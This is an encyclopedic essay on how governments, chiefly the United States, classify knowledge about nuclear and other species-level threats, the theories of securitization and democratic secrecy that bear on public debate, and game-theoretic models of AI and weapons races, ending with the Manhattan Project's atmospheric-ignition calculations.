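# Official secrecy and public debate about threats to human survival

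## How states classify dangerous knowledge, and the charge against it

Official secrecy is a government's practice of withholding information from its own public and from other states, and penalising people who disclose it. Governments do this mainly through classification, a legal marking that makes information secret. They kept secrets about armies, negotiations and spies long before anyone could endanger all of humanity. Since the 1940s they have also classified much of what they know about species-level threats, which are dangers that could destroy civilisation or end humanity, whichever country they start in. Nuclear weapons are the oldest and best documented case. Biological weapons are another, and the question of secrecy now arises over the most capable AI models.

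Critics charge that this secrecy moved decisions about everyone's survival into closed bureaucracies and turned a danger to humanity into a matter of national advantage. Defenders answer that it kept deadly knowledge from spreading. Most of the evidence on either side is American, partly because the United States has declassified more than the other nuclear powers, as one reviewer notes in Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues (2023), *Roundtable Review 15-11*.

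### Nuclear information: secret by statute

The United States has two classification systems. Congress created one in 1946, for nuclear information only. Presidents set the rules for nearly everything else through executive orders, which are instructions to their own officials.

The nuclear secrecy system grew out of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Its military head, General Leslie Groves, insisted on need-to-know, under which even people with a security clearance saw a secret only if their job required it. Quist, in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, traces this rule to civilian science administrators who wanted to convince the armed services that professors could keep secrets. The historian Alex Wellerstein, author of *Restricted Data* (2021), a history of American nuclear secrecy, guesses that perhaps one in a hundred of the project's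 employees knew before Hiroshima that its goal was an atomic weapon. Shapin (2021), in *Loose Talk*, repeats that guess and adds that, by Groves's count, officials had told seven members of Congress. Harry Truman learned of the bomb only after he became president.

The scientists who ran wartime secrecy expected the strictest restrictions to be temporary. The first draft of the postwar law, which Senator Brien McMahon introduced in December 1945, would have left basic research free and controlled only "related technical information". Legislators struggled to separate the two. Early in 1946, while a congressional committee was still working on the bill, Groves leaked news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Wilson (2021) suggests in *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a review of Wellerstein's book, that the new law's central category might never have existed without that leak.

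That category is Restricted Data, which the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 defined as "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", together with data on producing fissionable material and on using it for power. A second Atomic Energy Act, in 1954, explicitly added weapon design. Under the born-secret doctrine, any information that fits the definition is secret from the moment it exists, no matter who produced it, and officials can decide only whether to release it. A physicist with no clearance could legally work out something new about bomb design from published sources, but would break the law by showing it to a colleague. Quist points out that the physicist might not even have the right to keep it. Under the 1946 Act, anyone who passed on such data intending to injure the United States faced life imprisonment or death.

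Officials have used this power over private people sparingly. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over from the army, asked *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine complied and destroyed 3,000 copies already printed. Resistance grew from the 1960s, as companies hoped to profit from uranium centrifuges and laser fusion, and activists set out to oppose the arms race by exposing secrets. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from describing the hydrogen bomb, but later dropped the case. Falcone, in the roundtable by Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues, sees this history as a sign of weakness, because officials knew that the courts might dismantle the whole system if they examined it closely. Since 1998 only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary can rule that privately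 produced information is Restricted Data. A secretary first did so in June 2001, for a laser method of separating isotopes.

The 1954 Act also loosened the secrecy rules. American industry wanted reactors, and President Dwight Eisenhower wanted to share civilian nuclear technology with friendly countries. Congress therefore let officials release data that posed no "undue risk", an easier test than the old one, which had ruled out any adverse effect on defence. It added "public understanding" to the official reasons for spreading nuclear information. It also allowed for a category called Formerly Restricted Data, which is still secret despite its name and covers the military use of nuclear weapons rather than their design.

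### Everything else: secret by executive order

U.S. presidents have set the general rules for classifying information since 1940. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023), explains that presidents mostly base this power on the Constitution, and that the Supreme Court has never directly settled how far Congress may limit it. President Barack Obama signed the current rules, *Executive Order 13526* (2009), published by the Information Security Oversight Office.

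To classify information under the order, an authorised official must find that the government owns or controls it, that it falls into one of eight subject categories (including military plans and weapons of mass destruction), and that its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security in a way the official can identify or describe. The official classifies it as Top Secret if the expected damage is "exceptionally grave", Secret if it is "serious", and Confidential if it is less than serious.

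On paper, the order is fairly strict about abuse. Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or error or to prevent embarrassment, and if there is significant doubt about whether to classify something, they must leave it unclassified. They can be reprimanded or suspended for leaking, and also for overclassification, which means marking information secret when disclosing it would do no harm that the rules recognise. But the rule about doubt doesn't give anyone the right to enforce it in court.

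### From creation to release

Suppose that in 2026 a Pentagon analyst finishes a paper on how many people a particular nuclear strike would kill.

The analyst probably has no authority to declare anything secret for the first time, but the paper draws on other classified papers and on a classification guide, which lists which facts about a subject are secret and at what level. The analyst copies the markings from these sources, portion by portion, and uses the longest secrecy period among them. This is called derivative classification. According to the figures Shapin gives for 2015, derivative decisions outnumbered original ones by about a thousand to one.

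A colleague who wants to read a classified paper needs a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. Executive Order 13526 defines need to know in terms of "a lawful and authorized governmental function", so a citizen forming an opinion on nuclear policy does not qualify. A cabinet-level official could also put the paper into a special access program, which restricts it to a short list of readers. For the most sensitive programs, an agency head can deny access to everyone in the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the classification system, except its director.

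An original decision to classify normally lasts ten years and can last twenty-five. If archivists judge that a paper written in 2026 has permanent historical value, it loses its classification automatically on 31 December 2051, unless an agency claims one of nine exemptions. One exemption covers information that would help someone make or use weapons of mass destruction, and another covers war plans still in effect, including pieces of old plans that survive in current ones. An exempted paper comes up for declassification again in 2076, when as a rule only the identities of human sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction stay secret, and once more in 2101.

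All of this assumes that the paper contains no nuclear information of the kind defined by statute, but a paper about a nuclear strike very likely contains some. If it does, there is no deadline for its automatic release. American officials never release Restricted Data automatically, "due to its sensitivity", according to the Federal Register (2018). *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), in the Code of Federal Regulations, extends the ban on automatic release to Formerly Restricted Data, which can be declassified only if the Energy and Defense Departments both agree. The executive order's rule that no information may remain classified indefinitely applies to neither category.

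Records can stay classified even when nobody wants to keep them secret. The National Archives cannot declassify other agencies' records on its own and has to send them out for review. In a September 2026 proposal, *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, the Knight First Amendment Institute blames this process for delays of decades. Wellerstein told D'Agostino (2021) that some records he requests are still secret only because nobody has reviewed them. Reviewers are also inconsistent. An agency once sent him two copies of the same classification guide in which two reviewers had blacked out different passages, and he could sometimes read the full text by comparing them.

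### Britain and the Soviet Union

Britain, whose statutes were the model for the first American secrecy laws, presumed secrecy more broadly. Under the Official Secrets Act of 1911, an official who passed on any official information without authority committed a crime, even if no one had marked it secret. Parliament narrowed the offence in 1989. The Soviet Union had little use for a born-secret doctrine because state censors read manuscripts before publication. Historians still know much less about the inner workings of Soviet nuclear secrecy. Rindzevičiūtė, introducing a roundtable with colleagues, traces this secrecy partly to the bomb's scientists and engineers, who were committed to parity with the United States and distrusted the West.

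### Whose security?

According to D'Agostino, the idea behind Restricted Data was that the bomb posed such a singular threat to humanity that keeping it secret required its own legal category. Yet the test Congress wrote concerns "the common defense and security" of the United States, and the executive order likewise defines damage to national security as harm to American defence or foreign relations.

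This is national framing, which treats a threat to the whole species as a matter of one state's security against its rivals. If an official holds an estimate that a war would kill millions of people in countries that had no part in it, the order requires the official to consider whether disclosure would hurt the United States, but not whether those millions would be safer if they knew. The closest provision lets an agency head, entirely at their own discretion, release properly classified information in "exceptional cases" because the public interest outweighs the damage.

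The rules therefore frame the danger in national terms, but secrecy may not be the reason. Presidents and legislators answer to their own country's voters, and they might well frame the danger the same way if nothing were classified.

### Facts, decisions, estimates and policies

Technical facts, such as the dimensions of a component, help people build a weapon. Knowing that a government has decided to build one, how many people it is estimated to kill or who may order its use mostly helps people judge whether the weapons program is wise. Arguments about secrecy go wrong when they take a claim that holds for one kind of information and apply it to the other.

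Wellerstein criticizes the system but concedes a good deal to the censors on technical facts. He told D'Agostino that it is very hard to argue that releasing some small physical fact will improve democracy, while at worst the release could help a hostile state get its bomb sooner, and it can't be undone. He thinks the damage comes from accumulated secrecy, which isolates nuclear policy.

The two kinds can be separated to some extent. Hazel O'Leary, Secretary of Energy from 1993, released a complete list of American nuclear tests and the size of the stocks of weapons-grade plutonium and highly enriched uranium. According to a Federation of American Scientists review of Wellerstein's book, arms controllers wanted stockpile data from O'Leary, environmentalists wanted environmental data, and there was plenty of technical material that nobody wanted.

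American law observes the distinction only in part. The statutory definition covers the "utilization" of nuclear weapons as well as their design, and Formerly Restricted Data, which is mostly about use, is protected from automatic release just as weapon designs are. The distinction is also hard to draw, because an estimate of deaths can reveal the yield of the warheads and the choice of targets, from which an adversary could infer the plan. Officials who want to keep an embarrassing estimate secret can therefore often point to a sensitive fact in it, and sometimes that fact will be a valid reason for secrecy.

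### Five claims to test

The dispute bundles together several claims that could be true or false separately:

1. Secrecy closes decisions to outsiders.
2. It hides how large the danger is.
3. It degrades what insiders themselves know.
4. It entrenches national framing.
5. It buys protection worth these costs.

Critics make the first four, and the last belongs to the defenders.

Case histories and declassified minutes can help show whether secrecy closed a decision to outsiders, because they record who was in the room and who heard about it afterwards. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in 1953, in a passage Shapin quotes, that the people who influence policy can hardly outnumber those with the information to act. It is harder to tell whether a wider circle would have chosen differently, and openness does not guarantee caution. Falcone concludes from Wellerstein's history that once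 Americans learned a hydrogen bomb was possible, they wanted it so badly that Truman could scarcely have refused.

Researchers can investigate whether secrecy hid the size of the danger by comparing secret estimates with what officials told the public at the time, and then looking at surveys of what people believed. But finding that people were ignorant doesn't show that classification caused it. Wellerstein thinks that most Americans never grasped how large the nuclear stockpile became, and that they remain ignorant now that anyone can look up the figures, because the subject still feels forbidden. Experiments that give people the facts and measure what changes come closer to showing whether secrecy was the cause.

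The main evidence on what insiders know is organisational history, which looks at what planners left out of their calculations and whether an outsider with access would have caught it. Wartime compartmentalisation slowed the Manhattan Project at least once, according to Quist, and allegedly came close to causing a nuclear accident at a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Large organisations have blind spots even without secrecy, so an omission counts against classification only if classification helped keep it from being corrected.

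The claim about national framing is probably the hardest to test, because the causation could easily run the other way. States that already see each other as rivals have good reason to keep secrets. Groves wanted to withhold nuclear knowledge from "all other nations", apparently including Britain, before Congress had passed any nuclear law. Researchers can at least use formal models to work out what pattern to expect. Comparing countries, and comparing dangers that governments handled more and less openly, then offers some chance of finding out whether secrecy causes national framing or results from it.

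The evidence relevant to the defenders' claim is the history of proliferation (the spread of a weapon to states or groups that did not have it) and of outsiders' attempts to rediscover what governments were hiding. Wellerstein gave D'Agostino what he considers the most charitable version of the argument, which is that secrecy may never stop a determined state, but if it adds cost or delay, it gives diplomacy more time. He doubts that it does much, because politics, expense, treaties and sabotage explain most of the successes and failures he knows of, though he grants that the effect would be hard to detect even if it were real. Counts and audits of classified documents are also relevant, because if most of those documents never needed to be classified, governments could have had the same protection with much less public ignorance.

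## Theories and models of what secrecy does to debate and to rivalry

Critics of official secrecy usually think that declaring a threat to national survival serves to justify secrecy, which then makes the declaration hard to challenge. The first half of this argument comes from securitization theory, which the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security* (1998).

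### From a threat to a secret

In their account, calling something a security issue is a political act, whether or not the threat is real. A speaker, usually a government, claims that something the audience values may cease to exist, and that the danger is too urgent for the ordinary rules. If the audience accepts the claim, the speaker may break those rules. Secrecy is one of the exceptional measures they list, along with conscription and limits on basic rights. If the threat lasts for decades, the measures become part of established agencies and budgets, and nobody has to make the case for them again.

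Hobson and Corry (2023) point out in *Existential security* that Wæver drew this model from the period beginning around 1940, when institutions of "national security" took over from ministries of war, above all in the United States. When other scholars later wanted to extend the language of security to poverty and the environment, Wæver warned that this would apply its us-and-them logic to those issues too.

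In the critics' argument, applied to nuclear weapons, officials tell legislators that the nation's survival depends on having the bomb and keeping it from rivals. Legislators agree and make the information secret. Anyone who then wants to dispute the size of the threat or propose a different response needs evidence that only officials can lawfully see. Outsiders' objections are uninformed and sound that way, so officials can keep their original framing without having to win an argument. This last step goes beyond the 1998 theory, in which an audience could still change its mind.

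It has some psychological support. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), which applies securitization theory to advanced AI, argues that people resist an abstract account of a threat less when they have no direct experience to compare it with. Researchers who work with AI models every day know how those models fail, and published research and open-source code give outsiders similar knowledge. If that is right, a secret weapons programme should be unusually easy to securitize. But no listener has experienced human extinction either, so secrecy might in principle help someone who warns of it just as much. Another theory is needed to explain why warnings about threats to the nation prevail over warnings about threats to humanity.

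### Why states rarely act for humanity

Buzan and Wæver introduced the idea of macrosecuritization in 2009 to describe security claims on a scale larger than the state. The idea covered the Cold War, in which each side claimed to be defending a whole way of life. The political scientist Nathan Sears applied it to claims about protecting humanity as a whole. In *Existential Security* (2020), he proposed a security policy centred on human survival and warned that treating threats to humanity as national security matters could make them worse.

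In a doctoral dissertation finished shortly before his death in 2023, Sears tried to explain why states so often fail to take extraordinary action against such threats. He argued that the outcome depends on the great powers because no world authority can speak or act for humanity. Leaders hear two competing stories: that humanity faces a common danger and the powers must restrain themselves together, or that the nation faces an enemy who might get the dangerous thing first. The great powers may reach a consensus if the first story prevails among them, but if the second prevails, fear of the enemy outweighs fear of the catastrophe.

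Sears named three conditions that decide between the stories:

1. how stable the distribution of power among states is;
2. how much power the domestic groups promoting each story have over the state, and what their interests are;
3. what political leaders believe about the threats.

He traced them through three cases: the attempt to bring atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972), and AI from 2014 on.

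Secrecy is not one of the three conditions in Sears's theory, but it could affect the second and third, since classification shrinks the audience to people inside the state, many of whom have careers in national defence, and leaders form their beliefs from what those people tell them. It might also affect the first, because rivals who cannot see each other's forces may think the balance less stable than it is. But the theory would predict that great powers often fail to unite to protect humanity even without official secrets. Sears's cases fit this prediction. American and British officials hid the atomic project from almost everyone until August 1945, whereas AI researchers published much of their work during the years he studied, and the great powers did not unite in either case. Three cases are too few to show how much secrecy contributed to the failure in the atomic case.

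Matthew Rendall builds on Sears in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, and his explanation for the survival of nuclear weapons relies little on secrecy. The first part concerns timing. When the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it endangered humanity. Many scientists and some politicians called for international control or even world government, but Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, armies, alliances and careers depended on the weapons, and getting rid of them had become hard. Scholars of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma: a society can easily change a technology only while it knows too little about the harm.

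The second part concerns incentives. Many people believe that nuclear weapons make major wars rarer but would make a war far worse if deterrence failed. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of failure is 1 per cent a year. A leader who holds office for four years runs a risk of about 4 per cent and enjoys the peace in the meantime. The risk is 63 per cent over a century and 95 per cent over three. Each generation may therefore find deterrence a tolerable gamble for itself while passing most of the expected harm on to people not yet born, to other countries and to other species. The next generation then faces the same choice. Rendall doubts that voters consciously reason this way, since many who expect a nuclear war to kill them still rank it below unemployment or inflation as a problem. Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, had already attributed much of this neglect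 to psychological bias.

Uchaev and Kvartalnov, in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, offer another explanation that doesn't depend on secrecy. They argue that policymakers in a system of sovereign states tend to "eternalize" global dangers, treating them as permanent features of the world. They illustrate this with the atomic energy talks of the 1940s and the climate negotiations of 1987 to 1992. The climate case weakens the view that secrecy is the main obstacle, because climate scientists published their findings and an international panel summarised them for governments, yet states still didn't treat the matter as an emergency for the species.

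Rendall's first point still allows that secrecy may matter. If a society can easily change course only in the early years of a technology, then ignorance does more harm in those years than later. Nuclear weapons were most secret in their early years. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021) traces serious discussion of international control from 1944, when the public did not know the weapons were being developed. Secrecy could have helped to close off alternatives at the start even if incentives and habit explain everything since. A historian would then expect secrecy to have affected the first decisions about a weapon, and would expect declassifying the same facts forty years later to have much less effect.

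The contrast between nation and humanity can also be overstated. Lewis-Jones (2025) argues in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* that states will protect the species only if they come to see this as part of their own national security, which it is, since no state would survive a nuclear winter intact. On this view, the obstacle is that nuclear powers have made the weapons part of their identity and would feel insecure without them, even where the weapons make them less safe. National framing would then do harm when officials define the national interest too narrowly, and a better-informed public might broaden that definition without ceasing to think in national terms.

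### Who would speak for humanity?

Hobson and Corry share Sears's worry about nuclear weapons but criticise his remedy. They argue that declaring humanity the thing to be protected is itself a securitizing move, with the same dangers as any other. Someone has to decide what humanity is, what threatens it and which exceptional measures will save it, and they expect that person to come from one of the existing powerful states. They fear that existential security would amount to the practices of "a global security elite" working through the existing international hierarchy. They base this fear on past violence committed in the name of humanity or civilisation.

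Part of Hobson and Corry's argument depends on the difference between a threat and a risk. A threat is close and has an identifiable cause, while a risk is a condition that might someday lead to harm, which describes almost anything. Emergency powers that apply to risks therefore have no natural limit. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which they read as leading to surveillance of the whole planet. They also observe that writers on existential risk already count the spread of knowledge and some scientific research among the things to secure against.

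This complicates the dispute about secrecy, because a shift from national to human security might produce more censorship. Restricted Data is a partial precedent, since the idea of a singular danger to humanity helped to justify it. Considine (2025), in *Thinking through and beyond survival in a nuclear age*, goes further and questions whether survival should be the goal of nuclear politics at all. Under deterrence, survival rests on the threat of total annihilation, so appeals to survival can serve those who want to keep nuclear weapons as well as those who want to abolish them.

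Hobson and Corry's objection is a warning about what might happen, and it cannot be tested because no body has the power to classify information on humanity's behalf. Still, it shows that replacing the nation with the species leaves open who gets to know and decide, a question democratic theorists have worked on for longer.

### Officials who know and citizens who don't

In *Economy and Society* (1922), the German sociologist Max Weber attributed official secrecy more to officials' interest in power than to foreign enemies. He argued that officials are powerful because they know more than the politicians who nominally command them, and that they increase their power by keeping that knowledge to themselves. Weber regarded the official secret as bureaucracy's own invention. He granted that secrecy has a practical basis in diplomacy and military affairs, where an organisation faces outside rivals,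 but he thought officials defended it well beyond those areas. He expected them to resist any parliament that tried to gather information independently, because an ill-informed parliament is weak.

If secrecy exists to keep knowledge from enemies, as its defenders say, officials should stop guarding a secret once the enemy has it. Weber's account implies that they will keep withholding it from their own legislature.

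Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a sociologist and United States senator who chaired a commission on government secrecy in the 1990s, developed Weber's idea in *Secrecy* (1998). He described secrecy as a form of regulation that governs what citizens may know rather than what they may do. The government has to publish ordinary regulations, and a factory owner who dislikes a safety rule can complain about its cost. People often can't tell when secrecy affects them, and nobody complains about a document they have never heard of, so officials feel little pressure to keep the number of secrets down.

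Moynihan also thought secrecy made government stupider. Agencies treat secrets as property, hoarding them and trading them with other agencies, so even senior officials may not get what they need. His favourite example was the American intelligence estimates that greatly overstated the strength of the Soviet economy. He believed open criticism by outside economists would have corrected them sooner. Hoarding and the lack of outside criticism would explain how secrecy degrades what insiders know, but this one error can't establish that it does, because outside economists got the Soviet Union wrong too.

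Robert Dahl argued in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) that democracies had handed nuclear strategy over to "guardians", a small group who decide for everyone else because they supposedly know best. The case for guardians is that strategy is technical and most voters don't understand it. Dahl accepted that voters knew little, but he argued that choosing how many deaths to risk, and for what, is a moral judgement, in which physicists and generals have no special training. He proposed picking citizens at random, giving them time and expert help, and letting them deliberate on the hard questions. Classification would hinder such a group, because its members would need to see the evidence.

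In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), the literary scholar Elaine Scarry argues that nuclear weapons themselves are incompatible with democracy because they let one person kill millions of people within minutes, which gives Congress no chance to use its constitutional power to declare war. If she is right, openness would not restore much control, because the president could still order an attack alone even if officials declassified every war plan. But openness might help citizens change that arrangement before a crisis, if they wanted to.

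### When citizens can agree not to know

Defenders of secrecy can appeal to democracy too. In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson observes that democracy requires publicity, yet some policies that citizens want would fail if the government made them public. He proposes keeping the details of such a policy secret while openly debating the rule that permits the secrecy. People can approve of unmarked police cars, for example, without knowing which cars they are. They can also demand that officials disclose the details later, so that someone can check how they used the permission.

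The secrecy of bomb design meets this standard fairly well. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in public, and citizens knew that the government was not telling them how to build a bomb. Political theorists call this a shallow secret, because people know roughly what they don't know. A deep secret is one whose existence they don't suspect. Advance consent makes little sense for deep secrets. If planners had privately concluded that a war would kill vast numbers of people in countries that were not fighting, a voter who knew only that war plans existed would have had no reason to ask about that conclusion and could not have agreed to its concealment.

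A second difficulty arises only with threats to the whole species. Thompson's argument concerns citizens and their own government, but most of the people whom an American nuclear war would endanger are not Americans, and many are not yet born. They had no part in the debate of 1946. Advance consent can therefore justify a country's secrecy about dangers to itself much more easily than its secrecy about dangers to everyone.

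Even a well-justified rule needs someone to make sure that officials follow it. Rahul Sagar, another political theorist, argues in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) that judges and legislators can't do this well. Judges lack the expertise to say whether a disclosure would be harmful and tend to defer to officials who claim to know. Legislators on an intelligence committee depend on the executive for much of their information, and since they also work in secret, the public can't tell whether they are doing their job. A legislature that can disclose secrets on its own authority can misuse that power.

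Sagar concludes that democracies have to rely partly on unauthorised disclosure. He is reluctant because leakers and journalists answer to nobody, and an official may leak a secret to win a policy fight or damage a colleague. He therefore argues that a justified leak should reveal real wrongdoing, rest on strong evidence and do no disproportionate harm. The first condition would rule out some leaks about nuclear policy. A war plan can be lawful and still expose humanity to a danger that most people would reject, and an official who leaked it would be revealing a bad policy rather than an abuse of power.

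### True information that does harm

Thompson and Sagar assume that some secrets are worth keeping. In *Information Hazards* (2011), Bostrom tries to explain which ones and why. He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information, either because the information itself causes harm or because it enables someone to cause harm.

Bostrom distinguishes many kinds of information hazard, several of which matter for weapons. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a bomb's blueprint or a pathogen's genetic sequence. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that someone else could develop, such as the idea that a chain reaction might power a weapon. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something that is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has to search among many possible methods, so experts who loudly worry about one method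 shorten the search.

Attention hazards are the most troublesome kind for advocates of public debate, since debate largely consists of drawing attention to things. The risk depends on the subject. By 1950 every government already knew that nuclear weapons were worth having, so an open argument about how many people a war would kill could hardly have pointed anyone towards them, but public discussion of an obscure pathogen might well draw someone's attention to it.

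Bostrom observes that a society might reasonably commit itself to almost unlimited freedom of inquiry, despite the harm this can do, because norms of truthfulness are fragile and convenient exceptions could destroy them. He doesn't conclude that secrecy should be the default, and he counts the danger to these norms as an information hazard too. A censor who uses the concept therefore has to weigh the harm of a particular disclosure against the harm of becoming a society that hides things, which is much harder to estimate.

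### A race between two teams

States keep secrets about their progress in developing a technology, as well as about dangers and how to create them. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled how secrecy about progress affects a race to build the first powerful AI, though they intended the model for other technologies as well.

Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

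A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Capabilities range from 0 to µ, so µ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. A team can gain at most one point by abandoning all precautions, which is a large advantage if µ is 1 and a small one if µ is 10.

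The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own. For example, suppose two teams have enmity 1 and µ = 2.

In the *no information* case, neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose both are completely safe and one considers cutting its safety by 0.01. This would raise its chance of winning by 0.01/µ, or half a percentage point. Turning a loss into a win is worth 1, so its expected payoff would rise by 0.005. But the cut would also add a 1 per cent chance of disaster in the half of races the team would have won anyway, which would lower its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain equals the loss, so neither team has a reason to cut safety, and the risk of disaster is zero.

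*Private information.* Each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. In equilibrium each sets its safety at half its capability, so a team with capability 1.5 chooses 0.75 and one with 0.5 chooses 0.25. The weaker team takes more risk because it would probably lose if it were careful, and its lower safety only matters to it if it wins. The more capable team always wins. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the chance of disaster is one in three.

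*Public information.* Everyone knows everything, so only the gap between the teams matters. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3. If it chose a safety level of 0.5, its rival would go just below 0.2 to overtake it, because at full enmity a small chance of success is better than letting the leader win. The leader is secure only at 0.3, where the rival would need a safety level below zero to win. So the leader wins with a 70 per cent chance of disaster. In general, its safety level is the gap divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Averaged over all possible gaps, the risk is 5/12, or about 42 per cent.

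The formulas in the paper give the following risks of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (µ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information", and having no information is safest in every row. But official secrecy generally corresponds to private information rather than no information, because a government that classifies its weapons programme usually has some idea of its own progress and hides it from others. The choice between secrecy and disclosure is therefore a choice between the last two columns. Secrecy is safer where enmity is high or skill matters a lot, while disclosure is safer where enmity is moderate and recklessness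 gives an advantage, as in the fourth row.

This is because disasters arise differently under the two conditions. With private information, a winner is reckless only if it is weak, so a disaster requires both teams to be weak. With public information, a disaster can happen whenever the teams are close together, however strong they are. As µ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls faster than the chance of a close race.

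The table also holds enmity fixed, but secrecy might change it. Armstrong and colleagues mention in a footnote that secrecy can interfere with trust and so with agreements. Suppose two states with µ = 2 are open with each other and moderately hostile (*e* = 0.5). Their risk is 23 per cent. Hiding their progress lowers the risk to 19 per cent if their hostility stays the same, but raises it to 33 per cent if it makes each regard the other's success as no better than a catastrophe. Critics claim that secrecy entrenches national framing, which amounts to a high value of *e*. If they are right, this effect could reverse the model's conclusion.

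### How far the result holds

In this model the slightest lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax that assumption in a model of states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology. They vary how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners does more to improve a state's chance of winning.

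They find that revealing rivals' capabilities can make a race either safer or more dangerous. States compete less if they discover that they are far apart, but they have more reason to sacrifice safety if they discover that they are close.

Participants in the laboratory study *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) chose between safe and unsafe development, taking into account what their opponent had just done. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more readily. This fits the general idea that competition, and not just a taste for risk, makes people careless. It fits the public-information case less well, since there the leader's recklessness causes the disaster.

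Knowing that a technology is dangerous may not restrain those racing to develop it either. One version of the model in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) assumes that a technology stays dangerous after firms stop improving it, as nuclear weapons do after a state stops building them. In that version, even a severe danger stops the race only if it grows as the technology advances. A uniformly higher danger prolongs the race, because firms that may not survive anyway have less of a future to protect. A frightening estimate of what existing weapons could do might therefore affect leaders much less than an estimate of how much the next weapon would add to the danger.

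Rivalry may also produce secrecy. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect an AI race to encourage secrecy and so make public debate about the risks harder. The race models instead start from assumptions about who knows what and predict how rivals respond, so they can't help settle whether secrecy causes national framing or results from it.

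### What rivals know and what the public knows

All these models describe what competitors know about each other, and none includes a public. Each team in Armstrong and colleagues' model is a single decision-maker who knows the exact chance of disaster at every safety level, so no one can hide or underestimate the size of the danger. Bystanders' deaths affect the calculation only to the extent that the teams care about a disaster.

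The model can be used to describe how a better-informed public might alter the race. Voters might refuse to treat a rival's success as being as bad as catastrophe, which would lower *e*, or they might insist on a minimum level of safety. They could just as well become frightened of the rival, which would raise *e*. The American reaction to the prospect of a hydrogen bomb, as Falcone describes it, looks more like this last response.

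The models also leave out know-how. The information in them is about how capable each team is, so revealing it does not make a rival more capable. A leaked design would raise the rival's capability and narrow the gap. With enmity 1 and public information, a leader who is 0.6 ahead can maintain a safety level of 0.6, but has to drop to 0.3 if a leak halves the lead. Defenders of secrecy can therefore argue for keeping technical secrets, provided the leading state would use its lead for safety.

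It gives officials much less reason to hide an estimate of how many people a war would kill, since they could often publish a total without the details that reveal yields and targets. But rivals also read what a government publishes for its citizens, and they may learn from it how close the race is.

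## Case histories of nuclear decisions taken in secret

Small groups made the early decisions about nuclear weapons, although the race models treat each state as a single decision-maker. Enough of these groups' papers are now public for historians to say who belonged to them, whom they kept uninformed and for how long.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In July 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, met other physicists at Berkeley to discuss bomb design. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists eight who joined him. One of them, Edward Teller, realised that a nuclear explosion might be hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If that released enough heat to fuse the nitrogen around it, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere.

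Oppenheimer told his superior, Arthur Compton, of the worry that the bomb might ignite the air. Compton later recalled thinking that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run that risk. Further calculations soon persuaded the group, Teller included, that this could not happen, and the project continued. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, objects that wartime secrecy ruled out external review, so the calculation got less outside scrutiny than a typical academic paper. The people checking it also had a stake in the answer, because they wanted their country to have the bomb.

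Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument against atmospheric ignition in a secret report in August 1946, after five nuclear explosions had failed to ignite the air. They compared the energy that burning air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose. Where they were unsure, they exaggerated the danger, for instance by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react whenever they collide. The main loss comes from very hot electrons, which radiate energy that escapes because air is transparent enough to let it through.

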